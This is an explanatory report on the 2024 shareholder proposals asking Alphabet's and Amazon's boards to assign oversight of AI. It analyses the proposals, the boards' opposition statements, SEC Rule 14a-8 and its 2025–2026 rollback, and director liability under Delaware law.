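# Shareholder Proposals on Board Oversight of AI at Alphabet and Amazon in 2024: Trillium Asset Management and the AFL-CIO

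## Who filed the two proposals, and what can such a proposal do?

Public companies in the United States hold an annual meeting at which shareholders elect directors and vote on other business, including shareholder proposals. A shareholder proposal is a request to the company that one shareholder writes and all shareholders vote on. Most shareholders vote by proxy before the meeting, and few attend in person. Before they vote, the company sends out a proxy statement, which describes each item and gives the board's recommendation on it.

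In 2024, shareholders of Amazon and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, voted on which directors should oversee artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal at Alphabet was to add AI to the written duties of the Audit and Compliance Committee, the group of directors that oversees the company's major risks. The proposal at Amazon was to create a new board committee on AI and human rights. Both boards opposed the proposals, and shareholders rejected them.

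### The filers

Trillium Asset Management led the Alphabet proposal. Trillium is a Boston investment firm that chooses stocks partly on social and environmental grounds and presses the companies it holds to change. A lead filer submits a proposal and negotiates over it with the company, and co-filers formally join the proposal. In a letter to fellow shareholders on Alphabet's website, Trillium listed its Global Equity Fund as lead filer, alongside a co-filer.

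Amazon's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2024) lists the AFL-CIO Equity Index Funds as the filer of the Amazon proposal. The investment consultant Segal Marco Advisors acted for the funds. Most accounts, including Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Rebuff Studying AI’s Impact on Human Rights* (2024), shorten the name to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

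Trillium has no documented part in the Amazon filing. *Big Tech & Human Rights* (2024), the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' list of that year's proposals, gives Jonas Kron of Trillium as the contact for the Alphabet proposal and Erin Markiewitz of the AFL-CIO as the contact for the Amazon one. An archive page of Trillium Asset Management lists the 2024 Alphabet proposal, an earlier one at Alphabet and a 2015 request to Verizon on net neutrality, but none at Amazon. Lists of filings don't show how Trillium voted any Amazon shares it managed.

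### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Both filers relied on Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which adopted the first version in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), the SEC reasoned that state law already let shareholders raise certain matters at a meeting, but that once nearly everyone voted by proxy, a proposal missing from the company's proxy materials had little chance of passing. The SEC also thought that leaving such a proposal out misled voters.

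Under the SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, a shareholder can file a proposal after holding at least $2,000 of the company's stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one. Before the 2020 amendments, the SEC required $2,000, or 1 percent of the company's securities, for one year. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to meet these thresholds, and each may file only one proposal per meeting. The proposal and its supporting argument are limited to 500 words in total. The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, and the filer must offer times to discuss it with the company.

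A company can leave a proposal out only for a reason that the rule recognises. The reason can be a procedural error that the filer fails to correct in time, or one of 13 substantive grounds. Two of these grounds are particularly relevant to any request about AI oversight. One covers "ordinary business operations". The other covers requests that the company has already "substantially implemented", and a company whose board already oversees AI in some way could cite this ground.

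A company that wants to omit a proposal must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement, and the burden of proof is on the company. For decades companies sent those reasons with a request for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff state that they will not recommend enforcement action if the company omits the proposal. The letters are not binding, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in practice they heavily influenced which proposals reached a vote.

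If the proposal is included in the proxy statement, the board may print an argument against it, called the opposition statement, which has no word limit under the rule. The filer normally sees this statement at least 30 days before the company files the proxy statement, and can complain to SEC staff about materially false claims. The filer or a representative must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither appears and there is no good cause, the company may exclude all of that shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

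### What the vote decides

A shareholder proposal has very little legal force. State law gives a company's board the power to manage it, and the SEC long ago concluded that a proposal ordering the board to act is generally improper under state law. The main exception is an amendment to the bylaws. Because a company can exclude an improper proposal, filers write requests instead, and these make up the overwhelming majority of shareholder proposals. Both 2024 proposals were requests, so the Alphabet and Amazon boards could have declined them even if every share had been voted in favour.

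Requests can still have effects, because the shareholders who vote on them also elect the directors. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) gathers evidence for this from investors' comments to the SEC. The best example is proxy access, which spread from 6 companies to about 800. It gives shareholders the right to put their own candidates for director in the company's proxy statement. Another piece of evidence links passing a governance proposal to a 1.3 percent abnormal rise in the share price. McRitchie campaigns for shareholder rights and chose the evidence to make a case. The share-price finding also concerns proposals that passed, and neither AI proposal did.

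A losing vote still matters for the following year. If shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject within the past five calendar years, and most recently within the past three, the company may exclude a new proposal when the latest result fell below a set level:

| Earlier votes on the subject | Company may exclude if the latest vote was below |
| --- | --- |
| One | 5 percent |
| Two | 15 percent |
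| Three or more | 25 percent |

These are percentages of all votes cast, including insiders' votes. The higher thresholds are therefore hard to reach at Alphabet, whose founders hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none.

### What a committee charter is for

Boards divide their work among committees, and a written charter lists each committee's responsibilities. Adding a subject to a charter gives a few directors, whom shareholders can name, responsibility for a matter that had belonged vaguely to the whole board. It does not set a standard for the company's conduct in that area or bring in a director who understands the subject, and the board can later remove it from the charter.

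Before Amazon's 2026 meeting, for example, investors were angry that the company had left certain shareholder proposals off the ballot. They wrote a letter about the vote on the director Patricia Stonesifer, which is excerpted in *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026), from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). The letter was an exempt solicitation, a public letter that urges other shareholders to vote a certain way without collecting their votes. In it, the investors placed responsibility mainly on the nominating and governance committee "as per its charter", and named the three long-serving directors who they understood had sat on it. By citing the charter, they could direct their complaint about Amazon at particular directors, in an election where shareholders' votes are more than advisory.

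It is less obvious how much a charter amendment would add at Alphabet. Trillium conceded in its proposal, which appears in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), that the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter already covered data privacy and security as well as civil and human rights. One could fairly say that these categories already included AI risk. Trillium's answer was that the charter should name AI explicitly because it is so central to the company.

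### From disclosure to responsibility

Trillium's 2023 proposal to Alphabet, filed on behalf of the John Hancock ESG Large Cap Core Fund, was quite different from its 2024 one. Trillium asked the company to go "above and beyond" its existing disclosures and publish more quantitative and qualitative information about its algorithmic systems. The supporting text raised a concern then common in Washington, that such systems can produce discriminatory results in areas such as hiring, medicine and criminal justice. It cited the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had called for independent evaluators to test for such discrimination.

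Kron, Trillium's chief advocacy officer, presented the case at the meeting. IR Impact's *Investors call on Google bosses to be more transparent on AI* reports that Kron listed former Alphabet employees who had warned about AI's risks and told shareholders that this "steady stream of voices" should concern them. The board replied that it had to balance transparency against protecting users and their privacy. It said the extra disclosure would not give shareholders meaningful information and could do harm.

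The proposal lost on 2 June 2023, with about 2.18 billion votes for and 10.62 billion against, according to Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*. Its 17.0 percent support was the fifth highest among the 13 shareholder proposals in that year's proxy statement. Excluding insiders' votes raises that share. SHARE, a Canadian investor group, estimated that 47 percent of independent shareholders supported its own proposal on targeted advertising, which received 2.28 billion votes at the same meeting. The same method gives Trillium's proposal roughly 45 percent. That figure depends on SHARE's estimate of how many votes insiders controlled, but it suggests that a large minority of outside investors wanted the information.

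For 2024, Trillium asked Alphabet for board oversight of AI instead of more information. The new proposal would have made the Audit and Compliance Committee responsible for overseeing Alphabet's AI activities and for ensuring that management carried out the AI Principles, Google's published commitments on how it develops and uses AI. The change makes some sense because a board can always cite privacy or competition to oppose a demand for disclosure, as Alphabet's had done, but these are weak objections to changing a committee's charter. However, the change to the charter would not have given investors any new information about the company's algorithms, so they would have had to trust the committee to examine them.

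At the same 2023 meeting, shareholders had voted on a separate proposal for an independent assessment of that committee's role in overseeing risks to the public. The proposal, which appears in PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, received 8.36 percent of the vote, half as much as Trillium's disclosure request. This already suggested that this kind of request would have a harder time winning support.

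Trillium's 2024 proposal received a similar share of the vote, 7.40 percent by PRI's count. That cleared the 5 percent threshold for a subject with one earlier vote, but it would have missed the 15 percent threshold for a subject with two. So if Trillium had filed again in 2025, Alphabet could have argued that algorithm disclosure and AI oversight were substantially the same subject and that shareholders had turned it down twice. Trillium could reasonably have replied that one proposal was about publishing data and the other about assigning a duty.

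### Rule 14a-8 in late 2026

The rule is still in force, but the SEC has spent more than a year backing away from it. In October 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, suggested that companies could exclude non-binding proposals as improper under the law of Delaware, where both Alphabet and Amazon were incorporated at the time of the 2024 votes. He expressed "high confidence" that SEC staff would agree if a lawyer's opinion supported the claim. That argument would have applied to proposals like the two from 2024. But the staff received no request on that ground in the 2025–2026 season, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

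The same statement, of 14 August 2026, ended the no-action letter, so staff no longer answer any company's request to leave out a proposal. They had stopped answering most requests in November 2025, but still sent a letter of no objection to any company that stated it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out. Companies must still file their reasons, and a shareholder who disagrees can go to court.

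Companies did not start excluding many more proposals after the partial withdrawal. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*, cites a count by the law firm Freshfields showing that 66 percent of known proposals had made it into proxy statements by mid-June 2026, up from 59 percent a year before. Six federal lawsuits followed the withdrawal, and five ended well for the shareholders. These results predate the August statement, so they may be a poor guide to 2027.

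On 16 September 2026, the Commission proposed to abolish the rule and leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents (release 34-106383, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). It argues mainly that Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it regulate how companies solicit proxies, does not authorize such a rule. In a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the Commission also argues on policy grounds that the original justifications have not held up or have weakened, that the rule forces it to pass judgment on state law, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from working out their own arrangements. It estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year. McRitchie objects that the Commission assigned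 no dollar value to any benefit of the rule, and that boards can often rewrite bylaws without asking shareholders.

A 1947 federal appeals court decision, *SEC v. Transamerica Corp.*, is an obstacle to the Commission's current legal argument against its own power to issue the rule. The court upheld that power, which the Commission had gone to court to defend, and held that a company could not use its own bylaw to keep certain proposals from a vote.

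A second change in the release would affect proposals that reach a meeting without appearing in the company's proxy materials. Shareholders who return a proxy card appoint company officials to vote on their behalf. The amendment to Rule 14a-4 would give those officials more discretion in voting the shares on such proposals, unless the shareholder opts out. Alphabet's 2023 meeting had one proposal of this sort, on executive stock awards. It received 8,959 votes for and 12.8 billion against, presumably because management held nearly all the proxies.

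Comments on the plan closed on 20 November 2026. As of 1 December the Commission had not taken its final vote, which could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, whose members file many such proposals, called the plan an attack on shareholders' fundamental rights. A lawsuit could delay the plan, according to experts in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026), and some investors fear that the plan would lead states to compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights.

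## What did Trillium ask of Alphabet, and how strong was the board's reply?

Trillium's request appears as Proposal 11 in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024), which the company sent out six weeks before the 7 June meeting. Trillium asked the board to change the "purpose" section of the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter. It left the wording to the directors but required it to cover general oversight of AI and "ensuring management's comprehensive and complete implementation of its AI Principles".

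Overseeing AI activities is normal committee work. Ensuring that managers implement the AI Principles completely is closer to giving a guarantee, and the principles were very broad. In 2024 they said that AI should:

- benefit society
- not introduce unfair bias or make it worse
- go through design and testing with safety in mind
- remain under human direction and open to feedback
- have privacy protections built in
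- meet rigorous scientific standards
- be offered for uses consistent with the other six aims

Probably no one could show that Google had completely implemented the principle "be socially beneficial". Google also had a list of applications it would not pursue, such as technologies likely to cause overall harm. Trillium did not quote that list, although a committee could have checked compliance with it more easily.

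Alphabet and Trillium named different co-filers. Alphabet listed two Catholic communities, the Benedictine Sisters of Baltimore and the Benedictine Sisters of Mount St. Scholastica, and mentioned "a number of other co-filers." Trillium's letter to shareholders lists only Mercy Investment Services, which manages money for the Sisters of Mercy and was probably one of the co-filers Alphabet didn't name.

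### The evidence in the proposal

Trillium argued that Google had not put its principles into practice, citing mostly press reports from 2023. In August the *New York Times* reported that Google was developing AI tools for at least 21 kinds of personal and professional tasks, including life advice and tutoring, which it called a shift from the company's earlier caution. In September Google connected Bard, its chatbot at the time, to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive accounts. One prominent commentator called the result "a mess", and Google warned users not to give Bard any data they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Trillium also cited research into whether YouTube's advertising complied with children's privacy law, and two senators' call for a federal investigation.

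The evidence is uneven. The life-advice tools were still in testing, which the principles call for. The YouTube reports were about advertising to children and had little to do with the AI Principles. Bard is the best example, because Google released an erratic product and invited people to connect it to their email. But none of this shows what Alphabet's directors knew or did. That was part of Trillium's complaint, which said it was "unclear" to shareholders how the board resolved conflicts between the principles and the company's financial goals.

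Trillium also argued that Alphabet's AI could hurt diversified investors, who own small pieces of many companies. If the AI harms other businesses or the wider economy, these investors may lose elsewhere what they gain on their Alphabet shares. The board did not answer this in its opposition statement. It could have replied that directors are supposed to serve shareholders' interests in Alphabet, whatever else those shareholders own.

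### The board's two answers

The board replied that it already oversaw AI. It said the full board's meetings had "regularly and extensively covered AI issues", and that the committee regularly received reports from senior managers on new AI technology and its use in products. Below board level, it said, Google's AI governance teams worked with specialists in fields such as privacy, security, law and human rights.

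The board also argued that the charter already covered AI implicitly, because AI could affect any of the broad kinds of risk that the committee oversaw. It said that broad wording let the committee be "nimble and flexible", and that naming AI would therefore bring shareholders "no incremental benefit". It added that whether the charter named a subject did not indicate how much time the committee spent on it.

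The claim about existing oversight is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. In its reply, the board did not say how many of its six meetings in 2023, or of the committee's eight, dealt with AI. Nor did it give an example of directors delaying or changing a product.

The board's argument that the charter's broad wording already covers AI is weaker. *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, shows that the charter listed privacy and human rights alongside general categories such as legal, regulatory and reputational risk. The board would not have needed to list those specific topics if the general categories were enough.

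The board also treated specific wording as valuable elsewhere. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2021 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2021), the board's chair, John Hennessy, told shareholders that amending the charter had given the committee "increased oversight" of civil and human rights, among other matters. In the 2024 proxy statement, a few pages after its reply to Trillium, the board opposed a different proposal, arguing in part that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified" in the charter. If specific wording reassures shareholders about human rights, it would probably reassure them about AI too.

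The board called the change unnecessary but identified no other drawback. Adding one item to an open-ended list would hardly have made the committee less flexible.

The board could have made better objections. It could have challenged the word "ensuring", since directors supervise managers and cannot promise that a large company will follow seven broad principles everywhere. It could also have questioned Trillium's choice of committee, which already supervised the company's accounts, auditors and internal controls. Of the committee's three members in 2024, only Martin Chávez had a degree in computer science. Roger Ferguson was an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Robin Washington was a former finance chief of a drug company. Hennessy, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was not on the committee.

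On the other hand, all three committee members were independent of management, while the full board included the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google's two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Directors may find it easier to question a rushed launch when the people behind it are not in the room. Trillium did not make this argument, which is probably the best one for using a committee.

### Trillium's letter of 8 May 2024

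Trillium answered the board in an exempt solicitation, a letter to fellow shareholders. Its most useful point was that Microsoft, a leading competitor, had already included "responsible artificial intelligence" in the charter of its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. That makes it hard to call such wording impractical, though Trillium had no evidence that Microsoft's directors supervised AI any better because of it. SHARE (2026), which led a later proposal on the same subject at Alphabet, says Meta and Accenture also include AI in a committee charter.

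The letter also updated the list of mishaps. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Pichai called the failure "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes. Trillium argued that fixing products after release was a reactive and inefficient way to run a company.

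That is a fair criticism of management, but Gemini is an awkward example for a proposal about enforcing the AI Principles. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. The company seems to have overcorrected while trying to follow one of its principles, avoiding bias. A committee responsible for the principles might have demanded more testing, or it might have approved of the tuning.

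Trillium had a stronger case on Google's internal controls. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that Google was restructuring the small team that was its main internal watchdog on AI ethics, and that the team had lost its leader. The board did not mention this in April, even though it was asking shareholders to rely on the company's internal governance. The restructuring may have improved the team, but the board should have explained it to shareholders.

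Trillium's letter also cited polling by the public relations firm Edelman that showed trust in AI companies had fallen over five years from 61 to 53 percent worldwide, and from 50 to 35 percent in the United States. This polling matters less, because very few people read committee charters and amending one was unlikely to change public trust.

### Did Alphabet fail the ISS tests?

Trillium's most specific accusation was that Alphabet appeared to meet none of three criteria for board oversight of AI from ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises investors on how to vote). Trillium called these "three forms of acceptable board oversight".

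*AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, by Nikitas of the group's ISS-Corporate business, counts disclosures by S&P 500 companies in proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023. It does not set a standard for good oversight. A company counted as having board oversight of AI if it disclosed any one of the three things below, and Alphabet's 2024 proxy statement has something on all three.

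| What counted for ISS-Corporate | What Alphabet disclosed in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| The board or a committee is responsible for AI, or discussed it during the year | AI was a regular subject at full board meetings, and the committee received reports on it |
| At least one director has AI expertise | Several directors had backgrounds in computing, including Pichai, Hennessy and the founders |
| The company has an AI ethics board or similar body | An executive's biography mentioned Google's AI Responsibility Council |

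The council might not qualify, since Alphabet said so little about it, but the other two entries clearly do. Nikitas counted a director as an expert if they had worked at a company in AI or a relevant industry, or even just sat on such a company's board. By that definition every Alphabet director was arguably an expert. Trillium had dismissed what it called "unsupported assertions" in the opposition statement, but ISS-Corporate was counting unsupported assertions in proxy statements, so Trillium was wrong to say that Alphabet failed.

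Passing such an easy test is weak evidence of how well the board oversaw AI. Explicit oversight was still unusual, however. According to the same article, just over 15 percent of the S&P 500 met any of the criteria, mostly through a director's expertise, and only 1.6 percent disclosed that the board or a committee was specifically overseeing AI.

The practice Trillium asked for was rare in 2024, but most of Alphabet's largest peers had adopted it by 2026. *AI in Focus in 2025* (Rizak and Lomax, 2025) found that the share of companies disclosing some board oversight of AI rose by more than 84 percent in a year. By 2026, 63 percent of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies, had assigned AI to a specific committee, according to figures from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis cited by SHARE.

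### Would naming AI have exposed the directors to lawsuits?

Trillium suspected that the directors opposed the amendment because they wanted to limit their own liability. It offered no evidence, but it told shareholders that naming AI could give them a basis for holding directors responsible through votes, engagement "and litigation", which would make most directors wary.

Whether the amendment would have increased their exposure depends on the law of Delaware, where Alphabet was incorporated. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court later held that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously fail to monitor the one they have. In either case the shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness,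 and most of these suits fail.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholder suits over a board's failure of oversight can survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had made no effort to monitor food safety, the company's most critical risk. The board had no committee for the subject, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The court held that the managers' own compliance work did not excuse the directors.

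A charter's wording can serve as evidence in such a case. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a suit over two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to go ahead, noting that Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general but that its charter did not mention safety. Alphabet's charter treated AI in much the same way, so the board's argument about broad wording looks riskier for the directors than they may have realised.

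Naming AI in the committee's charter could therefore have protected the directors by showing that they had assigned someone to watch it. It could also have hurt them if the committee had then ignored serious warnings. In either case, minutes and management reports would usually matter more than the charter. So the motive Trillium suspected is possible, but a board that cared only about liability might well have accepted the amendment.

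The half of the request about the AI Principles would probably have added little legal risk. Courts have applied the oversight duty mainly to violations of law and have been reluctant to extend it to poor business judgment. Because the principles are voluntary, failing to enforce them would not normally be enough for a claim, though ignoring evidence that the company was breaking privacy or copyright law could be.

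### Google rewrites the AI Principles

In February 2025 Google replaced the principles that Trillium had wanted the committee to enforce. It replaced the seven aims with three broad themes: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, though the new text still refers to aligning with international law and human rights. SHARE calls the change a "consequential rollback" and writes that shareholders were left wondering whether the board had known about it.

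This exposes a gap in Trillium's proposal. The committee would have had to ensure that managers implemented "its AI Principles", meaning whatever principles Alphabet had at the time. Managers could have weakened the principles, and the committee would then have been enforcing the weaker version. The committee might have reviewed the change as part of its general responsibility for AI activities, but the proposal did not require managers to get its approval.

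Alphabet does give directors that power over some other policies. It created a Risk and Compliance Committee in 2025, and under the committee's charter, members review and approve all changes to the company's Code of Conduct. Asking for a similar rule for the AI Principles would have been a stronger request than Trillium's. Even so, the 2024 amendment would have given shareholders three named directors to question about the revision.

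### The charter since October 2025

The charter that Trillium wanted to amend no longer exists in that form. SHARE reports that shareholders sued Alphabet's directors over alleged anticompetitive conduct, and that the company agreed in a 2025 settlement to spend $500 million over ten years and reorganise its compliance work. On 22 October 2025 the board split the old committee's duties between an Audit Committee and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. Ferguson chairs both, and Chávez and Washington are members of both.

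Neither charter mentions AI. The detailed list of risks in Alphabet's *Audit Committee* charter now covers only finance, operations and infrastructure, and the new committee handles the company's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks". Trillium had argued that the board should name AI because it already named privacy and human rights. The board has since removed that inconsistency, as it no longer names privacy or human rights in either charter.

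The new charter also says that the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for any risk that the board or another committee oversees directly. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board said that it was ultimately responsible, as a whole, for AI risks, including those to human rights, and that the committees provided "multi-layered" oversight. A shareholder reading both documents could not tell whether the Risk and Compliance Committee is mainly responsible for AI or whether the exception applies.

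SHARE argues that the reorganisation left no committee clearly responsible for human rights. The board replies that a separate risk committee allows more specialised attention, which is a real advantage. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet is rethinking board risk oversight* agrees, drawing on experience, and notes that risk then does not have to compete with finance for a committee's time. But it also considers clear mandates essential, and Alphabet's mandates on AI are unclear.

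### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 11 November 2026 a shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 Alphabet directors and executives in federal court in California. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 74-page complaint. Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google train its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that the work was "responsible AI". He also alleges that Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because investors did not know about the legal risk. He brought the suit on the company's behalf, as a derivative suit, so any damages would go to Alphabet.

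According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the complaint accuses the board of ignoring warning signs as copyright and biometric privacy suits accumulated. This accusation resembles the *Caremark* claim against directors who have a reporting system and consciously disregard it. No court has tested the allegations, and Alphabet had not responded by 29 November.

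The complaint attributes "heightened responsibilities to identify, assess, and mitigate risks" to Chávez, Ferguson and Washington as members of the audit committee. The board had never added AI to the committee's charter, but the members' general responsibility for risk was enough for Rosen to make this claim. Rosen also wants the court to order changes in how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. Such an order would be binding, unlike a shareholder vote on a request.

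## What did the AFL-CIO ask of Amazon, and how did its request differ?

The AFL-CIO's proposal was Item 16 in the proxy statement for Amazon's meeting on 22 May 2024, about two weeks before Alphabet's. The AFL-CIO asked the board to set up a new committee of independent directors to address the human rights risks of developing and using AI. The committee would be free to meet employees, customers, suppliers and other affected people, and to hire outside experts. These freedoms could matter because directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers.

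The committee would have had little power beyond that. The AFL-CIO did not ask that the committee approve products or that managers report to it, and let the board decide how many directors would serve and how often they would meet.

### The AFL-CIO's case

The AFL-CIO gave three examples from Amazon's own business:

- In 2018 Amazon reportedly scrapped an experimental hiring tool that had taught itself to prefer male candidates.
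- In 2021 it reportedly took over a Defense Department contract for AI to analyse military drone footage, which Google had dropped after its employees protested.
- Its voice assistant, Alexa, reportedly told users that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen.

The hiring tool is the most relevant example, because discrimination in hiring is illegal as well as unfair. But Amazon abandoned the tool, which could equally suggest that its internal checks worked. In the drone contract, the software may have done exactly what the customer wanted, so directors would have had to decide whether Amazon should do such work at all. Alexa's false claims were a serious product failure, though calling them a human rights harm is a stretch. The AFL-CIO also mentioned deepfakes that Republican candidates had used against each other, but did not connect them to Amazon.

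The AFL-CIO's examples come from recruitment, government contracts and a consumer device, which shows how broad the subject is. Like Trillium's evidence, they do not show what the directors knew.

The AFL-CIO wanted a committee mainly for accountability. It acknowledged that Amazon had ethical guidelines for AI, but wanted shareholders to know "which directors are responsible for AI-related human rights risks". That information is more useful at Amazon than at Alphabet because Amazon's shareholders have a realistic chance of removing a director they blame. Amazon has one class of shares with one vote each, every director stands for election each year, and a director needs a majority of the votes in an uncontested election.

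### The board's reply

The board replied that its directors were already doing this work. The full board was responsible for risk overall and reviewed Amazon's AI technologies as part of its regular review of the business. It had also divided particular risks among four committees:

| Committee | Main duties | Meetings in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominating and Corporate Governance | Human rights, ethical business practices, sustainability, choosing directors | 7 |
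| Leadership Development and Compensation | The workforce, including discrimination and safety; executive pay | 5 |
| Audit | Accounts, legal compliance, risk assessment | 6 |
| Security | Data protection and cybersecurity | 3 |

The board relied on the first three in its opposition statement. It expected AI to become part of more and more of Amazon's products and operations. It said it would be "far more effective" for each committee to handle AI within its own field, so a separate committee would be "redundant and inefficient". The board added that no peer company had a committee solely for AI risks.

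Amazon's board had better evidence of existing oversight than Alphabet's did. Elsewhere in the proxy statement, it said the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee had reviewed Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, and how people might misuse it. The board did not mention this review in its reply to the AFL-CIO, even though the AFL-CIO had quoted a United Nations warning about facial recognition and mass surveillance. However, none of the committees listed AI among the subjects they had reviewed in the past year. Those lists were not exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence of neglect.

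Much of the reply was about Amazon's managers and products. The board cited the Responsible AI Policy that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, published in September 2023. The policy bans seven uses of AWS's AI services, including deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking and weapons that kill without human authorization or control. Customers who use the services for decisions that affect people's rights, health or safety must assess the risks and arrange human oversight. The board also cited voluntary commitments that Amazon made at the White House in July 2023, its part in Britain's AI Safety Summit, and its membership of a US government safety consortium.

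These are real commitments, but they don't address the AFL-CIO's question about directors. The policy also doesn't cover some of the AFL-CIO's examples. Analysing drone footage is not itself a lethal act, and the rules on important decisions, as the board described them, apply to AWS's customers, not Amazon's own recruiters.

The board's best argument was that Amazon uses AI in everything it does. The risk from software depends heavily on how it is used, so directors who already follow hiring or data security should be better judges of AI in those areas than a committee that sees only the technology. Companies don't have a board committee for software for much the same reason.

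But the AFL-CIO objected to this very arrangement. If every committee handles some AI, no director has to answer for all of it, and an unhappy shareholder can only blame the board as a whole. The board cared more that the directors overseeing AI understood the setting, while the AFL-CIO cared more that shareholders could hold specific directors responsible.

### A hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose that Amazon starts using software to rank job applicants, and that it marks down women, as the abandoned tool reportedly did.

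The Leadership Development and Compensation Committee would be the natural place to deal with it. Under Amazon's *Leadership Development and Compensation Committee Charter*, its members monitor how the company attracts employees and receive reports on complaints of workplace discrimination. Complaints may not reveal much about hiring software, because applicants rarely learn why it ranked them low. The committee would depend on managers to test the tool and report the results.

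The Audit Committee would get involved if the tool appeared to break employment law. Amazon's *Audit Committee Charter* covers legal compliance and significant internal audit reports, but leaves complaints of workplace discrimination to the other committee.

The Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee would have no formal role, even though it oversees human rights, because its charter excludes workforce and compliance matters. If AWS sold the same software to other employers, the committee would be responsible for it, since the charter covers risks from Amazon's dealings with customers. Two groups of directors could then be examining the same flaw separately.

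The AFL-CIO's proposed committee would handle both cases. Its members could talk to recruiters and rejected applicants, and hire a statistician to compare men's and women's scores. If the members ignored the problem, shareholders would know whom to vote against.

However, unless the board rewrote the existing committees' charters, one would remain responsible for hiring and another for compliance, so managers might have to brief three committees about one tool. The division would also be awkward because one committee would handle bias by human recruiters and another would handle bias by software, although recruiters and software often make hiring decisions together.

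The new committee's powers would have added less than they seem to. Both charters already let directors hire advisers at Amazon's expense, and the board said that all its committees could meet employees. The board did not say the same about customers or suppliers, but the charters do not prevent such meetings. The main gain would have been a group of directors with a clear duty to look at AI and the time to do it.

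United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution 2026* (2026) proposes a council, made up mostly of warehouse staff and other frontline workers, to review AI in hiring, scheduling, discipline and pay. These workers would probably notice a faulty scheduling system sooner than directors would. But shareholders could not vote them out, so the council would not provide the kind of accountability that the AFL-CIO wanted in 2024.

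### A new committee or a line in a charter?

The AFL-CIO asked for a bigger change to the board than Trillium did, but on a narrower subject. Trillium's request covered all of Alphabet's AI activities, whereas the AFL-CIO's committee would have dealt only with human rights, leaving matters such as the cost of data centers to other directors. Amazon's board obscured this limit when it described the proposed committee as one for "risks solely relating to AI technology".

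The AFL-CIO's narrower subject had the advantage of a standard that Amazon can't rewrite, the "internationally recognized human rights" mentioned in the supporting statement. Google, by contrast, rewrote its own AI Principles in 2025.

A new committee would have taken more time from directors and the managers who brief them than Trillium's charter amendment, but probably not much more at a company of Amazon's size. Of the ten independent directors up for election in 2024, eight sat on only one committee. The extra work would not have to mean extra pay. According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), directors receive only stock, and the board has not varied the awards by committee. Trillium's amendment would have added to the work of an already busy committee.

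Amazon's board might also have worried about setting a precedent. Two other shareholders asked for new committees that year, one on public policy and one on the financial impact of the company's policy positions. If the board had agreed to all three requests, it would have gone from four committees to seven.

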